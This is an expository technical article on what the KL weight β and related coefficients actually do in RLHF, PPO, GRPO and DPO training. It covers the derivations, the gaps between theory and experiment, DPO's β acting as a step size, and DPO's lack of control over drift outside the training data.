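# Why KL weights and temperatures in AI alignment training often do not mean what their derivations say

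## What the KL weight means in the theory

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on a measure of response quality, such as people's judgments of which of two answers is better or an automatic check of whether a final answer is correct. The measure is imperfect, and a model that maximises it unchecked can produce nonsense that scores well, or repeat the same few phrasings. Most training methods therefore also penalise the model for moving away from the model it was before this further training, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL weight, β, is the coefficient on this penalty. Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as the most popular form of regularisation as of 2026.

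In theory, the KL weight β, the reward and the starting model determine the exact distribution over responses that training should end in. But the derivation assumes several things about training, so whether trained models match that distribution is an empirical question, and the value of β alone doesn't establish a fact about the trained model.

### The objective and its exact solution

In this literature, a policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy gives response y the probability π(y), with the prompt left implicit. The reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the one training started from, gives it the probability ρ(y). The reward r(y) is a numerical score for the response, which may come from a reward model (a second network fitted to human comparisons) or from a checker that returns 1 or 0.

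KL divergence compares the two distributions, and it has a direction:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/ρ(y)]  (reverse KL)

KL(ρ, π) = Σ ρ(y) log[ρ(y)/π(y)]  (forward KL)

Reverse KL averages over the trained policy's responses. As Lambert explains, it is large when the policy assigns high probability to responses the reference gave low probability. Forward KL averages over the reference's responses and is large when the policy assigns little probability to responses the reference often produced. KL is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability. Some papers swap the names "reverse" and "forward", so the formula is a safer guide than the name.

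The objective that training should maximise is the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL:

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π, ρ)

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used a KL term when training GPT-2 on human comparisons, and they gave several reasons for it. The term keeps the policy random and in the region where the reward model is still valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task itself, since they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty for coherence.

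The solution takes four steps. First, write both terms as one average over the policy's responses and pull out −β:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log[π(y)/ρ(y)] − r(y)/β }

Second, since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), fold it into the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log{ π(y) / [ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }

Third, notice that the expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it. The result is the tilted optimum:

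π_β(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Fourth, substitute this back in:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π_β)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. So π_β is the only policy that maximizes the objective. The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains this derivation, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the same mathematics is the standard way to justify variational inference, a much older technique for approximating probability distributions.

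The last line gives exactly how far any policy falls short of the maximum, which is more useful than the maximum alone. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the identity that the shortfall in the objective equals the coefficient times the KL from the current policy to the tilted optimum.

Take a prompt with two possible responses. The reference gives the good one probability 0.1 and the bad one 0.9, and the rewards are 1 and 0. The formula then gives:

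| β | Probability of the good response | KL(π, ρ), nats | KL(ρ, π), nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 6.70 |

Reverse KL cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats, in this example, because the good response can become at most ten times as likely as before. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.05 adds less than 0.01 nats. The same β also produces different amounts of drift on different prompts. At β = 0.5, a prompt on which the reference succeeds 50% of the time ends with an 88% success rate and 0.33 nats of KL, while one on which it succeeds 1% of the time ends with a 7% success rate and 0.08 nats.

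The objective does not directly penalize the forward KL in the last column. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during real training and found that raising β reduced the reverse KL drastically but the forward KL much more slowly. In the table, the forward KL falls faster than the reverse KL, so the pattern in those runs does not follow from the formula in general. *ARMOR* attributes the pattern to training that dropped some of the reference's valid lines of reasoning.

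### Three readings of the same number

β is a price. Rearranging the tilted optimum gives r(y) − β log[π_β(y)/ρ(y)] = β log Z, and the right-hand side is the same for every response. A response that has become e times likelier than it was under the reference must therefore carry exactly β more reward than a response whose probability has not changed. The same holds at the margin for the policy as a whole: at the optimum, one further nat of KL would bring in reward at a rate of β per nat. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, uses this language when he writes that β prices movement away from the reference.

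β is also a temperature. For any two responses a and b,

π_β(a)/π_β(b) = [ρ(a)/ρ(b)] × exp{[r(a) − r(b)]/β}

This is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics with negative reward in the place of energy, as Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, observe. A very high β leaves the reference as it was. A very low one concentrates probability on the highest-reward responses that the reference could produce at all. (Decoding temperature, which sharpens or flattens each next-token distribution when a finished model generates text, is a different number.)

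Responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy at every β, which the word "temperature" obscures. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers as β shrinks towards zero. If one correct solution started out a hundred times likelier than another, it stays a hundred times likelier. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue on these grounds that a low β combined with equal rewards tends to specify a target with one dominant kind of answer, so training can lose variety even when it optimizes the objective correctly.

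The third reading starts from a KL budget. Suppose someone wants the highest expected reward with KL(π, ρ) at most ε. The standard method attaches a multiplier β to the constraint and maximises E[r] − β[KL(π, ρ) − ε]. Since βε is a constant, this is the same objective as before, but β is now the value that makes KL(π, ρ) equal ε. In the example, a budget of 0.41 nats and a weight of 0.5 select the same policy. A budget above 2.30 nats never binds, so its multiplier is zero.

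A fixed KL weight β and a fixed limit on KL are interchangeable only while nothing else changes. Doubling every reward does not change the best policy under a fixed limit, but it moves the best policy further from the reference under a fixed β. Ziegler and colleagues held β constant in some runs. In others, they set a KL target and let a controller raise or lower β by up to 2% at each step, depending on whether measured KL was above or below the target. The value of β in those runs was therefore a result of training.

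For binary rewards, Dymetman proposes replacing β with the target success rate, which people can interpret. 1/β equals the log-odds of the target rate minus the log-odds of the reference model's rate. Raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 requires 1/β = log 81, or β ≈ 0.23.

All of these readings share a limitation. In the tilted optimum, β appears only in the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward and β by ten changes nothing. Song and Zhu make this explicit by writing the coefficient in the code as λ and the overall reward scale as a, and defining β as λ/a. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt also has no effect, because it cancels with Z. β therefore has units of reward per nat, and a value such as 0.02 is incomplete without the reward scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, found the best human ratings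 at coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02. Song and Zhu used 0.375 in their main runs, but these numbers alone don't show which project penalised drift more heavily.

### How PPO, GRPO and DPO use the weight

The common methods all approximate π_β, because computing it directly would require summing over every possible response. Each method does this differently and uses β in a different place.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the algorithm behind the classic form of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores each one at its end. At every token, the code also subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the policy's log-probability for that token minus the reference's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this layout as the usual one. The algorithm then makes tokens more likely if they led to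 a higher total reward than expected, including the penalties, and less likely if they led to a lower one.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a variant of PPO that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. It samples several responses to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In its original form, the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, weighted by β. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward r, so the same β can give a stronger or weaker penalty relative to the reward. Dymetman notes that some later work drops the penalty.

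DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on a fixed data set of response pairs, one preferred and one rejected, and samples no responses during training. In its loss, which is derived from the tilted optimum, β multiplies the preference margin. This margin is how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference does.

PPO and GRPO also clip updates, using the ratio of each token's probability under the policy being updated to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once that ratio has moved past the clip range in the direction the update is pushing it, the token gets no further update. With a clip range of 0.2, a common setting and the one Song and Zhu used, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping does not appear in J(π). It limits each step relative to the most recent policy, so a long series of permitted steps can still lead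 far from the reference policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use language models safely as predictors, points out that PPO therefore restrains each step in addition to applying the explicit penalty.

### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the tilted optimum as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π_β is the posterior, which is the original model updated on the assumption that its responses should earn high reward. β sets how strongly the reward updates the reference. In the example, the prior odds of a good response are 1 to 9, and the evidence multiplies them by 2.7 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In the terms of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a strong penalty means a modest update,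 and a weak one means treating the reward as close to absolute truth.

Under this reading, training may go wrong because the target distribution fails to capture what people want or because the trained model fails to reach that target. Korbak and colleagues want developers to treat these as separate problems. The distinction is useful for understanding β because a coefficient can specify an excellent target that the trained model never gets near.

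The equivalence is algebraically exact, but it explains less about what β is than it seems to. A reward model's score is the log-likelihood of an observation only once someone decides how many units of score count as one nat of evidence, and choosing β is that decision. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

People also disagree about whether the posterior is worth having. One view is that the trained model should be a conditioned version of the original predictor, because feedback on hard questions will always be flawed and a model that stays close to its data is easier to reason about. The value of β then matters a good deal. The other view is that the penalty serves to keep the policy where the reward model is still accurate, and that without this concern the best policy would give the best answer every time. On this view, β needs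 to work in practice, whether or not it equals any temperature.

### What the readings assume

The price, the temperature and the multiplier are all properties of π_β. They carry over to a trained model only under these conditions:

- Training reaches the optimum. The formula contains no learning rate and no number of steps. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models training on noisy checkers as a differential equation, finds that any β above zero gives the process a single stable resting point. That establishes where training heads, and leaves open how much of the way a real run gets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two procedures with the same theoretical optimum: dividing β by the iteration number while keeping the original reference, and keeping β while resetting the reference to the latest model. If every iteration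 had converged, the results would have matched. The resets did better.
- The reward scale stays fixed. Ziegler and colleagues saw to this by normalising their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's responses.
- The gradient of the KL term is right. Training code estimates KL from sampled tokens, and an estimate can have the correct average value and still push the policy in the wrong direction.
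- The responses come from the current policy, since reverse KL is an average over exactly those responses. On-policy methods roughly satisfy this. Offline methods, which learn from a fixed data set, do not.
- The model can represent the optimum. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* assumes a "general non-parametric policy class", that is, any distribution whatever, and Korbak and colleagues warn that the posterior may lie outside what a given network can express.

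The condition on representation matters more as β falls, as Dymetman shows with a toy case of five responses, three of them correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost exactly as the reference would. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. If the ideal policy is unavailable and the choice is between these two, the second has the higher objective value once β is below about 0.06, even though an unconstrained optimum would have kept the variety of correct answers.

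Failing to converge can also distort β far more than it distorts the objective. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, if training stops when the good response has probability 0.9, the identity above shows that the policy has reached 94% of the best attainable objective value. A training curve would look almost finished. But the effective KL weight, meaning the β whose tilted optimum matches the observed policy, is about 0.23, more than twice the configured 0.1.

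### Three tests for a coefficient

A coefficient can be useful for tuning without meaning what its derivation implies, so it helps to ask for three things separately.

The weakest test is whether KL and reward move in the predicted direction. With everything else held constant, a lower β should give a higher reverse KL and a higher training reward. The theory doesn't predict how people will judge quality, so InstructGPT's poor ratings at coefficients of both 0 and 2 don't contradict it. A β sweep in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), run with a version of DPO that trains on fresh samples, roughly matches the theory. The best checkpoint had a KL of 0.061 at β = 0.1 and 0.887 at β = 0.002. Ratings by the study's gold standard also rose as β fell, though not at every step.

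The test of amount is whether the outcome moves as far as the formula implies, that is, whether the effective KL weight equals the written one. For small departures from the reference, the formula implies that halving β doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL. In the sweep just mentioned, cutting β fiftyfold raised the KL about fifteenfold, while this rule predicts a 2,500-fold increase. The rule breaks down for larger departures, and those KL values come from smoothed curves, so the result casts doubt on whether the two weights are equal but does not refute it.

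If β determines the outcome, then the learning rate, number of steps and random seed should matter little within the ranges people use. But in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β and different seeds sometimes ended up with quite different KL, which is why they built the controller. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once KL reaches a threshold.

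Song and Zhu come closest to testing all three fairly, under conditions that favour the theory. Qwen3.5-9B had to pick the next step of a task from a short list, with seven options in a safety-testing task and four in a physics task. Each destination had a fixed reward. Song and Zhu used fresh samples and did not divide rewards by their standard deviation. With so few options, they could measure the whole distribution by drawing 4,096 answers from each starting point. They also reset the reference after every round of four optimisation steps. If each round reached its optimum, the tilts would multiply, and m rounds at weight β₀ would give the same result as one optimisation against the original model at β₀/m.

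They recovered the effective weight from a property of tilted distributions. For two tilted distributions built on the same reference, the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions equals the difference in 1/β times the difference in mean reward. Everything in that equation except 1/β is measurable. The written weight was 0.375, but the effective weight was 3.04 times that in the safety task and 3.45 times that in the physics task. With the effective weight, the formula predicted the changes in individual choice probabilities fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89. The trained policies therefore looked like tilted versions of the reference, but at a different β from the one in the code.

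Further runs of the safety task varied the written weight β and the number of optimisation steps per round. When β was 1.5 or higher, the effective weight was close to it. Cutting β fourfold, from 1.5 to 0.375, lowered the effective weight per round only from about 1.5 to about 1.14. Keeping β at 0.375 and running eight times as many steps per round lowered the effective weight to roughly 0.375, as the theory predicts. Changing β therefore moved the effective weight in the predicted direction, but by the predicted amount only when β was high or training was long. Over this range, β affected the result less than the number of steps did. The answers in this task were at most 32 tokens long, with a handful of possible outcomes.

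## The DPO coefficient as a hidden step size

In Song and Zhu's experiments, the written β set a target, and the number of optimisation steps determined how far the policy moved toward it. In DPO, β affects both the target and the progress toward it, because β is part of the loss function and changing it also changes the size of the gradient updates. At a fixed learning rate, lowering β can therefore leave the trained model closer to the reference policy, when a lower KL weight should let it move further away.

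### From the tilted optimum to the loss

Write λ for the KL weight in the original objective, so that DPO's coefficient can keep the name β. Solved for the reward, the tilted optimum becomes

r(y) = λ log[π(y)/ρ(y)] + λ log Z

So anyone who has the optimal policy can work out the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO treats the policy in training as the optimal one for some reward, and adjusts the policy until that implied reward fits people's choices.

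This requires a model of how people choose. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that someone prefers response w to response l is

P(w over l) = σ([r(w) − r(l)]/s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The preference-noise scale s sets how large a reward gap must be for people to choose consistently. They pick the better response 73% of the time when the gap equals s, and 95% of the time when it equals 3s.

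Both responses answer the same prompt, so λ log Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is λ times the preference margin:

r(w) − r(l) = λΔ, where Δ = log[π(w)/ρ(w)] − log[π(l)/ρ(l)]

The model then gives the observed choice a probability of σ(λΔ/s). Define β = λ/s, take the negative logarithm, and the result is the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(βΔ)

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual version of this derivation, which sets the noise scale s to 1, so β equals the KL weight λ. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) keeps s in the formula. The comparisons alone cannot separate λ from s, because a KL weight of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives every choice the same probability as a KL weight of 1 with a noise scale of 10. In PPO, one can look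 up the reward scale in the code, but DPO has no explicit reward.

If a fraction p of people would prefer w, the average loss for that pair is lowest where σ(βΔ) = p, which means Δ = log[p/(1 − p)]/β. With p = 0.75, the best margin is about 11 at β = 0.1 and 110 at β = 0.01. The best margin is inversely proportional to β, as one would expect if β were a KL weight. But many data sets contain each pair only once, with one label. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. No finite margin is best, so the final margin depends on when training stops increasing it.

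### What β does to each update

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

dL/dΔ = −β σ(−βΔ)

*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the two factors in the slope of the DPO loss scale and saturation. The scale is β, and the saturation factor is σ(−βΔ), which starts at 1/2 and shrinks as the margin Δ grows. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the slope by the learning rate, so halving β halves the first update, just as halving the learning rate would.

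At the start of training, the slope is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01, so the larger β pushes ten times harder. The slopes become equal at a margin of about 31, and at a margin of 50 the larger β pushes only about a sixth as hard as the smaller one. A larger β therefore gives a stronger push at first, but that push fades sooner. Which run ends further from the reference depends on the learning rate and how long training continues.

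This probably explains why researchers describe the same coefficient in opposite ways. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, treat β as the strength of the KL constraint, so a smaller value lets the policy move further from the reference. By contrast, He and colleagues write that smaller values give softer updates and "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise describes a smaller β as weakening the preference signal. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) uses the more neutral phrase "temperature or scaling parameter".

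He et al. built a training method on their reading. Language models rated about 60,000 preference pairs for the size of the quality gap and for confidence in the label. Pairs with large, clear gaps got a β of up to 0.3, and doubtful ones got values near 0.03. If these values were KL weights, they would hold the policy closest to the reference on the pairs with the clearest gaps. The method improved on a tuned single β for two of four models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers. He et al. also prove that a per-pair β differs from a per-pair loss weight, since a fixed weight rescales the update without changing when it saturates.

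Most variants of DPO have the same factor of β in the slope. Kruzhilov points out that IPO, a variant with a squared-error loss, has the reverse problem. Its initial slope is −1/β, so a smaller β gives a larger first update.

### Where training stops

Kruzhilov models the end of training with a tolerance, τ. Once βσ(−βΔ) falls below τ, further updates on that pair are negligible. The tolerance lumps together the noise from small training batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ, and therefore

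Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

If β is at most 2τ, the slope is already at or below the tolerance when training begins, so the formula predicts that training won't change the margin. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above the dead zone, the predicted final margin rises with β to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. With τ = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012, and the predicted margins are about 424 at β = 0.002, 464 at the peak of 0.00276, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The tenfold increase in β from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore cuts the margin only about fivefold.

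The peak's location also depends on the learning rate. In this model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate if nothing else changes, so doubling the learning rate would halve the β at which the peak occurs and double the margin at that peak.

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter model, on about 36,000 human preference pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data set. The runs used SGD with the same learning rate throughout and five random seeds for each of four β values. At the first logged step, the gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β, as the formula for the slope requires. After six passes through the data, KL(π, ρ) was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01. So far this is the order a KL weight would produce. But at β = 0.0005, where a KL weight should have allowed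 the most movement, it was 0.04. (Kruzhilov calls this quantity forward KL, but the formula is that of reverse KL.)

A denser sweep, with one to five seeds per setting, shows the rise and fall in more detail. The predictions use τ = 0.0006, and the measurements come from the point in each run with the best validation score.

| β | Predicted Δ* | Measured mean Δ | KL(π, ρ), nats per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
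| 0.0005 | 0 (dead zone) | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0015 | 270 | 73 | 0.61 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The runs with β = 0.0015 and β = 0.01 ended with almost the same average margin and similar KL, although the second β is nearly seven times the first. The finished model's margin is therefore not enough to identify which β was used.

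The table is weaker evidence for the formula than it might appear. Kruzhilov estimated τ from this same sweep, so the position of the peak is an input. The formula also describes a single pair, and most of the measured averages are between a quarter and a third of its values. Its main success is matching the shape of the curve on either side of the peak. It does badly in the dead zone, where the model should not have moved. The KL at β = 0.001 was 0.35 nats per token, which is a lot of movement, so "slow zone" would be a better name.

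### Equal losses, different models

Because β and Δ enter the loss only as a product, loss values from runs with different β are not comparable. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. As β shrinks, the loss at any given margin approaches log 2, or about 0.693, which is also its value before training. At small β, the policy can therefore move a long way while the loss curve stays nearly flat.

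Kruzhilov compared two sets of DPO runs on UltraFeedback, a data set of about 61,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4's scores. One set used β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. The other doubled β and halved the learning rate, which leaves the first SGD update unchanged. Averaged over four seeds, the training and validation loss curves nearly coincided, and the final validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522. But the KL was 0.81 nats per token at the smaller β and 0.28 at the larger. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, was 48.6% at the smaller β and 62.4% at the larger. Someone comparing the two settings by validation loss alone would have missed these differences.

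This comparison also gives the KL reading of β a fairer trial than the sweep did. With the first update held equal, the remaining effect of β is on saturation, and the smaller β did lead to more drift. How much more varied widely:

- Halving β roughly tripled the KL on UltraFeedback. In a single-seed comparison on HelpSteer3 it raised the KL about tenfold, though there the run with the larger β had hardly moved.
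- Cutting β to a third raised the KL six- to eightfold for a three-billion-parameter Ministral model.
- The same cut raised it only two- to threefold for a Qwen model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless dialogues. In this case the training-loss curves did not coincide.

So β pushed the outcome in the predicted direction each time, but there was no consistent exchange rate between β and KL.

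### Why Adam hides much of the problem

Language-model training usually uses Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain SGD. These optimizers keep a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divide the first by the square root of the second. If β multiplies every gradient, it scales both the numerator and the denominator by β, so it cancels.

To see when the cancellation fails, write a parameter's gradient as βh. Adam's update, ignoring sign, is

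learning rate × avg(h) / [√avg(h²) + ε/β]

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, 10⁻⁸ by default in the software Kruzhilov used. β matters as a step size only when ε/β is no longer small compared with the typical size of h. From training logs, Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training the two are equal at a β of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about 10⁻⁵ for a model with a different architecture, Mamba-2, on HH-RLHF. The threshold then falls by orders of magnitude as gradients grow. Kruzhilov puts the standard range of β at 0.01 to 0.2, far above either figure. AdamW runs did show a dead zone, but at β values of 10⁻⁶ and below, while a run at β = 0.001 clearly learned.

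Once Adam cancels the step-size effect, β affects training through saturation, not as a weight on KL. Saturation takes time to appear: at a margin of Δ = 5, the factor σ(−βΔ) is 0.49 for β = 0.01 and 0.45 for β = 0.04, compared with 0.50 for both at the start. Until βΔ becomes sizeable, Adam makes almost the same updates at either value, and how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. A short run at a low learning rate can end before β has made much difference.

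Adam also weakens the effect of saturation once it occurs. If the gradients from all pairs shrink together, Adam's divisor shrinks too after a delay, and the updates recover some of their size. β then acts mainly by changing the balance between pairs, because pairs that already have wide margins lose influence sooner at a larger β.

### Tuning β and the learning rate together

Recent experiments with Adam-type optimisers are consistent with this explanation, though most measured quality rather than drift. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with AdamW over a grid of learning rates and β values. At four billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, meaning the best model would win about 84% of head-to-head comparisons. The gain from DPO over the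 starting checkpoint was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below where it started. The best settings for chat quality and for fixed-answer benchmarks shared a β of 0.01, but their learning rates differed by a factor of five.

The best β also changed with the data. On a preference set called Dolci, β = 0.01 gave the best overall results at every model size. On UltraFeedback, β = 0.04 with the highest learning rate in the shared grid did best for every model except the smallest. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine shared settings on each data set was the worst on the other. The UltraFeedback runs had about 470 steps, compared with about 2,030 for Dolci, which may partly explain why a high learning rate worked best there. The exact optima are uncertain because the best values often lay at the edge of the grid and Mahadik and colleagues trained only one seed per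 setting.

They also found that choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave, on average, a model about halfway between the best and the worst. Kruzhilov's point about comparability explains only part of this. Even among runs with the same β, the rank correlation between lower loss and better benchmark results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

When researchers have measured something closer to drift, both β and the learning rate have affected it. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) used DPO to train a model that edits molecules. Higher learning rates produced larger edits. At a fixed learning rate, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 made the edits smaller, with diminishing returns. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, neither β nor the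 learning rate mattered much for a small model trained to detect paraphrases.

The common practice of tuning β before the learning rate can hide how the two interact. *Pre-DPO* (2025), for example, describes a search over seven β values from 0.005 to 1 at one learning rate, followed by a search over learning rates for the two best β values. The first search compares β values at only one learning rate, so it may discard a value that would have done better at another.

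Earlier sweeps do show orderly effects from changing β. Liu and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with β between 0.1 and 0.005. As β fell, the policy ranked the preferred response above the rejected one more often. For the model based on Mistral, the share of pairs ranked this way rose from 50% to 70%. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.0 to 16.3 at β = 0.01, then dropped to 12.4 at 0.005. The other model's output degenerated at 0.005. Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model at β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and found that smaller values gave longer answers.

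These results are compatible with Kruzhilov's account. All of the β values were above the peak in the HelpSteer3 sweep, where a lower β means more movement, although the peak would be somewhere else under a different training recipe. The results are good evidence that β is a useful control within one recipe, but they give little reason to expect a β of 0.1 to have the same effect in two different recipes.

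### A normalised loss

Kruzhilov's proposed repair is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant so that it starts at zero:

L_norm = (1/β) log[(1 + e^(−βΔ))/2]

Dividing the DPO loss by β gives a loss with slope −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. The learning rate alone then sets the size of the first update, while β still controls the margin at which the gradient fades. If training stops when the slope's magnitude falls to a tolerance τ, the final margin is Δ* = (1/β) log[(1 − τ)/τ]. For a given τ, this margin is inversely proportional to β, with no dead zone or peak.

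Dividing the loss by a positive constant and subtracting another does not move its minimum. With SGD, a normalised run should therefore reproduce a standard one if its learning rate is β times the standard rate. On HelpSteer3, the two versions had length-adjusted win rates of 55.5% and 54.7% over eight seeds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kruzhilov does not claim that the new loss trains better models than well-tuned DPO.

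That equivalence is also a good reason not to overstate the problem. Retuning the learning rate for each β already compensates for much of it, and Adam does so automatically at ordinary values. The experiments are also small. Kruzhilov's models had at most about four billion parameters, and all of them used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. The effect could be stronger or weaker in full training of larger models.

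The normalised loss makes training easier to monitor. In a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the standard loss curves overlapped, but the normalised loss ended at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02. Kruzhilov also calls the normalised values comparable across β, which is too strong. The same margin of 100 gives a normalised loss of about −38 at β = 0.01 and −28 at β = 0.02, so telling which of two policies has moved further still requires measuring the margin or the KL directly.

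## Why the DPO coefficient does not limit drift outside the data

The DPO loss depends only on preference margins, each of which compares the two responses in a training pair. Reverse KL, in contrast, averages over all the responses the trained policy might generate. The DPO loss therefore does not directly limit how much probability the policy moves to responses that appear in no pair, and changing β does not add such a limit.

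The DPO loss has no KL penalty, although many descriptions of DPO imply that its coefficient, β, limits drift outside the data. Lambert describes β as balancing reward against the KL divergence between the final model and the reference. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination in models that read images, goes further and argues that DPO's KL penalty makes it "mathematically impossible" to learn responses the reference would never generate. That is true of the objective from which DPO is derived, which does include the penalty.

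### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The data compare only A with B, and people split evenly between them. The DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of zero, whatever β is.

The reference has a margin of zero. So does a policy with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, because A and B have both become 9.9 times less likely and the factor cancels. Both policies have a loss of log 2, the lowest these data allow. But the second policy gives response C 90% of the time, and its reverse KL is

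0.1 log(0.05/0.495) + 0.9 log(0.90/0.01) ≈ 3.8 nats

Each tenfold cut in C's reference probability adds about 2.1 nats to the policy's KL divergence from the reference. If that probability were one in a million, the same policy's divergence would be about 12 nats, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Under the original objective, this policy would be optimal only if C earned 6.8β more reward than A or B. The comparisons contain no information about C, so they are equally consistent with any reward for C, including this one.

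### Coverage and the claimed equivalence

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Importance of Online Data*. Their central concept is coverage, which is how well the distribution behind the data (here the reference, ρ) covers the responses a policy might give. Global coverage requires a finite constant C_glo such that π(y)/ρ(y) ≤ C_glo for every response y and every possible policy π. One possible policy always gives the response that is rarest under the reference, so C_glo must be at least 1/ρ(y) for that response.

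The other assumptions favour DPO: people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a bounded reward, and the reward implied by the DPO policy has a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference policy's responses. Even so, if global coverage fails, some policy that meets this error bound has infinite reverse KL.

The proof again uses three responses, but now the reference policy assigns C zero probability. It starts from the optimal policy and lowers the implied rewards of A and B by √ε. This multiplies their probabilities by exp(−√ε/β), and the lost probability goes to C. With a reward error of √ε = 0.01, C gets about 10% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 0.01.

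A second construction by Song and colleagues does not require any response to have zero probability, which matters because language models give nearly every string some positive probability. The reference gives one response a probability of one in 10,000, and the implied reward overrates that response by 10 and is exact everywhere else. The mean squared error is 0.01. But if the true rewards are equal and β = 0.1, the policy gives that response almost every time, with a reverse KL of about 9 nats and a forward KL of about 91.

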